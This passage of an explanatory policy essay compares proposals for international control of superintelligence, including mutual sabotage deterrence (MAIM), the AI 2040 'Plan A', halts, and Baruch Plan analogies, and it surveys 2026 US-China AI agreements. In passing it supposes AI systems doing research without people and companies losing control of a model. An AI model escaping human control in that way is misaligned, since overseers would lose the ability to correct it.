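In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that such an advantage is possible and that rivals would attack to prevent it. They mention a Baruch-style international consortium only briefly, as a form of monopoly that has attracted less interest from policymakers. They mainly criticize an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, which they think China would not tolerate. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that they had stopped pursuing them.

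Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state seemed close to dominance through AI, or to losing control of it, another state would disable the project. That second state might begin by spying, then steal model weights or quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or power plants, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each state would expect this response, so it would have less reason to seek dominance.

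Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because large data centres are hard to protect. They estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue from nuclear history that the American monopoly gave way to mutual vulnerability, which governments then had to maintain. The 1972 treaty on missile defences stopped the superpowers from building shields that might have encouraged a first strike, and they want similar understandings against fortifying data centres. They would also put the largest data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory.

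Unlike George Eliot's ultimatum of 1949, MAIM assumes that both sides can carry out the threat, so neither can safely use it to gain a monopoly.

### What would a rival have to see?

For MAIM to work, governments must be able to tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

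The main criticism, from MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), is that other countries could not reliably detect that such a project was approaching. A company can hand over its research to AI gradually, so that no single step seems serious enough to justify an attack. Developers also struggle to predict their next model's abilities, and foreign intelligence services know less than they do.

Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten other targets to get inspections, but that would look more like blackmail and could easily lead to a wider conflict.

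MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a rival. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, and both have kept going at a slower pace.

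Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, a nuclear attack. Researchers at RAND also object that a country loses about as much by stopping an AI project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics judge MAIM too much by the standards of nuclear retaliation. A state would act to prevent a dangerous project, so it would not have to absorb an attack first or prove who had launched one. It also does not need an exact red line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no country has tested the limit.

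Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about speed by arguing that, in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They also think sabotage can help without stopping a project, because the threat of it could push a developer towards less dangerous methods or make it spend money on protection. They hope this would give governments enough time to agree on verification.

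This reply deals well with the lack of a precise red line, but it doesn't solve detection. Hendrycks and Khoja rely partly on poor security at most AI laboratories, which lets foreign spies learn what they are doing. Yet they also call for better security to keep model weights from terrorists. A laboratory could perhaps keep out criminals but not a major intelligence service, but a government would then be relying on its spies still getting in to avoid a mistaken attack.

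MIRI worries that AI development could approach the line gradually, which is more plausible now that companies use AI for a growing share of their research. It would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip production or the concentration of computing power. Crossing that line would be easier to observe, but drawing it there would also prevent some useful AI and make the threat more like enforcing a halt.

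Another weakness of mutual sabotage is that a country falling behind has less to lose from it. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares such a country to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. The country might attack before its rival had done anything especially dangerous.

### Letting many companies catch up

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents a newer proposal, Plan A, as a story about what governments should do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while other countries sometimes try to thwart it. Zvi Mowshowitz calls one part of the proposal "a version of MAIM" in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

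*Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Dozens of companies reach the frontier, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040.

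An international monopoly reduces racing by keeping everyone else far behind, so its owner has to guard its secrets and other countries have to trust that owner. Plan A instead tries to remove the lead. Because research is public under the plan, outsiders can question a company's claims about safety, and no small group can easily gain exclusive control of superintelligence.

The plan also reverses the order of the steps proposed in 1946, since China would get American algorithms long before the most dangerous systems existed. This would address the Soviet complaint about that order.

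But it might make the deal unacceptable to the leader. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most attractive to China are those Washington is least likely to make, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. A defender of the plan replies in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more. That is plausible, though it means at least one government must usually have some reason to fear the race besides the risk of losing it.

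### Keeping everyone's computers vulnerable

Plan A would protect against cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction". Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains how this might work. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, where the United States could destroy them. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

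This protection matters because the plan slows software improvements but lets computing power grow. Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

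If the deal collapsed, the race that followed could be far more dangerous than the one the deal had replaced. A party that cheated could also use algorithms that companies had published but regulators had banned anyone from running. Forethought compares the accumulated computing power and ideas to dry tinder.

Other countries would have to detect cheating and respond within days or less. They would also have to be willing to respond, and Forethought worries most that they wouldn't be. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, could stop a country from punishing cheating under Plan A. China, for example, would lose its own data centres if it destroyed those of the United States.

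China might also be worse placed to race afterwards. In the plan's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent. Countries keep some chips in storage, beyond the reach of the deterrent, and the United States has ten times as many in storage as China. Destroying the data centres would therefore increase the American advantage from less than twofold to tenfold.

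Forethought adds that both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robot industries too, or they could quickly rebuild. By then, that could mean destroying most of the physical economy. Programming AI systems to bomb a violator's data centres without human approval would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then be catastrophic.

Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall but leans towards limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could add chips later, but persuading them to destroy chips and factories that people had come to depend on would be much harder. However, better software can leak to secret projects and may produce systems whose reasoning is harder to follow. Forethought also worries that the plan would leave China in a stronger position if the agreement failed.

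### Plan A or a halt?

Several critics of Plan A think the strongest alternative is a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose. The two sides mainly disagree about how the world would get out of each arrangement. Supporters of Plan A argue that a halt has no good way out, because researchers would spend years without more capable models to study or to help them make superintelligence safe. If the treaty then collapsed, they might have made little progress on safety during the delay.

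Supporters of a halt answer that an international body could let development resume once researchers produced convincing evidence of safety. Opponents reply that the world would then be following something like Plan A anyway, after losing years of useful work.

Part of the disagreement is about how long any deal would last. Eli Lifland, who helped write Plan A, estimates a roughly 35 to 40 percent risk that an agreement would dissolve or be badly weakened within five years. If that risk stayed the same for the next five years, it would total around 60 percent over a decade. Lifland thinks this favours making progress on safety while the deal lasts, and that better AI might help stabilise it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another of the plan's writers, ranks the collapse of a deal as a bigger risk than secret projects.

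But the same risk gives governments a reason to avoid building up computing power. A halt that failed after three years would leave the world with roughly the chips it had at the start, plus any produced secretly. Plan A would leave the world with many more chips, more capable AI and, if all went well, better methods of controlling it. A halt therefore looks safer if the agreement is likely to collapse suddenly, while Plan A looks better if governments can maintain the agreement long enough to benefit from the research.

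A halt is also simpler to administer. Plan A requires regulators to judge repeatedly how much more capable AI can safely become, while companies are eager to continue. In a discussion of the plan's announcement, a co-author conceded that a halt "might even be better than Plan A".

Participants in the same discussion also disagreed about publishing research. One feared that open publication would spread an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, each could secretly use it without the other knowing. Publication would remove that exclusive advantage but also give the algorithm to many people whom no treaty could easily monitor. The plan tries to slow the discovery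 of better algorithms, so its safety depends heavily on how well that works.

### Which proposals still need trust and inspection?

| Proposal | Does it need the rival's consent to begin? | What others must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Steps modelled on SALT | Yes | Little at first, then AI systems through audits |
| Chips for Peace | No | Where chips go and whether members regulate their companies |
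| AI cartel | Yes, if the rival is a leading power | Military AI systems |
| MAIM | No | Research in rival laboratories, at first through spying |
| Plan A | Yes | Data centres and frontier research worldwide |

Chips for Peace can begin without a rival's trust because it excludes the rival. That makes it more feasible than the Baruch Plan, but a race between the United States and China could continue. MAIM can also begin without trust, although Hendrycks and Khoja expect its more stable forms to include verification and enforcement. Governments that resist inspectors in ordinary times might be even less willing to admit them from a country that is threatening sabotage.

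Plan A would require at least as much openness as the Baruch Plan did, since companies would have to publish their research as well as declare their equipment. Its supporters hope to make up for a lack of trust by controlling the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the aim as a "trustless" deal, in which neither side could cheat. Some opponents call the necessary tracking a global panopticon. Forethought's objections suggest that the deal would still depend on each government believing that the other would carry out an extremely costly threat.

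Under MAIM or Plan A, countries would deliberately show rivals where to strike. The Soviet Union had reason to fear in 1946 that inspectors would reveal the same information. This exposure is less one-sided if each country can hit the other, as the United States and China can today. Other countries would have less protection. Forethought points out that if European companies reached the frontier and put some of their data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy those centres if Europe cheated.

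## Have governments taken up the idea?

No government has publicly proposed putting frontier AI under international ownership. Governments have taken much smaller steps than these writers want, and the steps are easiest to compare by what states would share. Sharing information is the least demanding, followed by adopting common rules and then allowing inspections to check compliance. Shared ownership is the most demanding, because an international body would hold the models or the chips, as the Atomic Development Authority would have held the world's uranium.

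### From OpenAI's proposal to the Global Digital Compact

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in a post called *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The agency would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released and secured their models.

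The proposed agency would carry out inspections, like the atomic agency that governments founded in 1957 and unlike the one Baruch proposed. The post also suggested something closer to Baruch's idea. Governments could keep the leading developers from racing by setting up a joint project that many existing efforts would become part of. Alternatively, everyone could agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year. The post didn't explain who would own the joint project, and the proposal for an agency got far more attention.

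That June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. He then appointed advisers to study the options. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), did not recommend an agency, but said states might need to consider one, with powers to verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

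A few days later the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel reported in July 2026 on who has the world's computing power.

On the scale above, the Compact falls under information sharing. It created no agency partly because it is a non-binding declaration that states adopted by consensus. Inspectors need a legal right to enter a data centre, which states normally grant by treaty, as they did for the IAEA. Consensus among 193 countries also favours measures that no country strongly opposes, such as a panel that publishes reports and doesn't require anyone to open a laboratory to inspectors. The UN's own advisers had not called for an agency either, so no major power had to argue against one.

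### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

The most direct attempt to revive the 1946 plan by name comes from Rufo Guerreschi, whose historical claims came up earlier. In 2014 he founded the Trustless Computing Association, whose *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* described a coalition of NGOs, and later of states, that would establish a federal intergovernmental organisation for AI. The coalition took over a campaign that Guerreschi was already running. According to *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, the new organisation would own a state-of-the-art AI laboratory.

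In a later fundraising post, Guerreschi says less about institutions and more about results. In his view, the treaty must reliably prevent superintelligence and grave misuse and make power and wealth less concentrated worldwide. He accepts that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than sign a treaty that led to an authoritarian dystopia, but he argues that careful treaty-making would make such a dystopia unlikely.

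The coalition's strategy is to persuade President Trump to lead a treaty together with China's president, Xi Jinping. Guerreschi thinks that about a dozen people could persuade him, including Vice President JD Vance, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The coalition has profiled these people and others, including the Pope, in a memo of more than 350 pages based on over 500 articles and videos. In October 2025 it made what Guerreschi calls a "persuasion tour" of the United States.

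The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is very small for such a large aim. It has ten member NGOs, including PauseAI Global and a working group of the World Federalist Movement, and more than 40 advisers. When Guerreschi wrote the post, the whole team was made up of volunteers and the coalition was spending $7,500 a month. Nearly all its money came from one $60,000 grant. In a later appeal, the coalition put the total raised at $70,000. An earlier appeal by Guerreschi, in *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, raised nothing.

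Guerreschi also lists prominent people who have suggested or mentioned a Baruch Plan for AI, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Ian Hogarth and Nick Bostrom, though he makes clear they are not members. He calls this a consensus, which is too strong, because Bengio called the plan "an important avenue to explore" and Bostrom has since argued for leaving AGI with companies.

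### Another nuclear precedent

Politicians who compare AI with nuclear weapons may have a model other than the Baruch Plan in mind. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders urged a treaty with China and cited Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Their best-known arms agreement, signed in 1987, eliminated both countries' land-based medium-range missiles and allowed each side intrusive inspections of the other. It did not involve international ownership, which the Baruch Plan had proposed.

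The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is probably a better precedent than the Baruch Plan for an AI treaty between the United States and China. Both sides already had the missiles and destroyed them over the same period, so neither had to give up a programme while its rival kept one. Gorbachev agreed to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States, which suggests that the side with more to give up will sometimes accept an unequal bargain. However, the missiles were never as important to the Soviet Union as AI may become.

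### What Trump and Xi agreed in Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, to meet again by November. They also agreed to open a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that it was not clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

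The White House's name for the dialogue, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading, because "super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese State Council's text, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". So the summit did not open negotiations on superintelligence as Yudkowsky and Soares or OpenAI's founders use the word.

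Officials from both countries spoke well of the result. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because the groups could keep disputes from escalating.

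In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the dialogue's purpose in more detail. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

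All of this is information sharing, which is less than Scher and colleagues would ask for even in the early stages of their route to a treaty. A channel for discussing incidents could still be valuable, because a government that sees an AI-driven attack on its networks may not know whether its rival ordered it or a company lost control of a model. The original hotline opened in 1963, nine years before Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their missiles.

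### What they added in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent described an agreement on the military use of AI as one of the trip's main achievements. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. The second version is much narrower, because it would not cover a drone that picks its own targets in a small clash.

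Either version is a rule, and the September agreement contained none. Either also goes further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent mentioned no way of checking compliance, and it is hard to think of one. An inspector can count data centres but can't easily find out whether an officer or a computer decided on a strike. Neither version would limit the AI systems either country trains.

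The Chinese account is vaguer. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the foreign ministry's version, in which Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump also called for cooperation. It describes no specific mechanism. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" without specifying them. It also reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

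Meanwhile the United States was trying to extend its lead. On the Monday before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips for China, including chips in other countries' data centres that Chinese customers can rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes the meeting left unresolved. Bessent said that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition.

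He was probably right about that, and it helps to explain why the two sides could agree, since neither had to slow down. In September Sarah Kreps told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Critics who say that a leading country will not negotiate away its lead would have predicted much the same result. But this supports them only weakly, because there is no sign that either side proposed a limit on training.

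The Shenzhen summit made no more progress on nuclear weapons than on AI. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. If governments are unwilling to start talks on nuclear weapons, despite decades of practice at verifying limits on them, they are unlikely to start talks soon on a much more ambitious treaty for AI.

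### What each president says about international control

Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, has "robust regulation" instead of "globalist regulation". Either wording would cover an international owner of frontier AI, but "robust" would also cover strict American rules.

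Xi sounds more willing. At a conference in Shanghai that July, he called for shared rules and technical standards, and China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Chinese officials would find it easier to explain a treaty on those grounds after the essay, though it is not a negotiating position.

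Guerreschi's coalition concludes that "Trump is the bottleneck". Trump's speech supports this up to a point, but the coalition assumes too much about Xi. A government can call for global governance without giving up much, and the Soviet Union called for a ban on atomic weapons in 1946 while it was developing its own. Xi has asked for rules and coordination, but he hasn't offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, much less to hand the data centres over. Nobody will know how much he would accept until Washington makes an offer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

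### The United Nations tries again

The UN returned to the subject on 23 September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI. OpenAI asked less of governments that month than it had in 2023. In a statement quoted by ABC News, it asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats. Bengio also appealed to the UN in September. His standing among AI researchers gives his appeal weight, but he does not represent a government.

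On 23 November Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. How much this would share with the Baruch Plan depends on what the overseers could do. The oversight would amount to inspection if they could enter laboratories and test models, but it would add little to the UN's existing panel if they could only read what companies and governments chose to publish.

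Guterres made the call four days after Trump's speech in Shenzhen. American opposition predates that speech. In September 2025 a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The General Assembly could adopt a framework without American support, as it endorsed the majority's atomic plan in 1948 without Soviet support. But the framework would have as little effect on the United States, the country that matters most here, as the 1948 endorsement had on the Soviet Union.

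Guterres's term also ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to deal with the deadline. Zaidi and Dafoe advise idealists to look for departing officials like him, but Henry Stimson, their example from 1945, could at least put his case to the president of the country that had the bomb.

### Who has proposed sharing what?

| Proposal or agreement | Who is behind it | What it would share |
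|---|---|---|
| *Governance of superintelligence*, 2023 | OpenAI's leaders | Rules and inspection, with a joint project as one option |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | UN member states | Information |
| Baruch Plan for AI | Guerreschi's coalition | Ownership, through a joint laboratory |
| Treaty with China, September 2026 | Senator Sanders | Rules, and inspection if it followed the 1987 treaty |
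| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Information |
| People involved in military decisions, November 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | A rule without inspection |
| Global framework, November 2026 | Guterres | Rules, with oversight he has yet to define |

The two entries that come close to international ownership are from a company and a campaign. Some governments do own AI supercomputers together through EuroHPC, which the European Union and its partner countries founded in 2018. But its members remain free to build whatever they like on their own, so EuroHPC resembles CERN more than the Atomic Development Authority.
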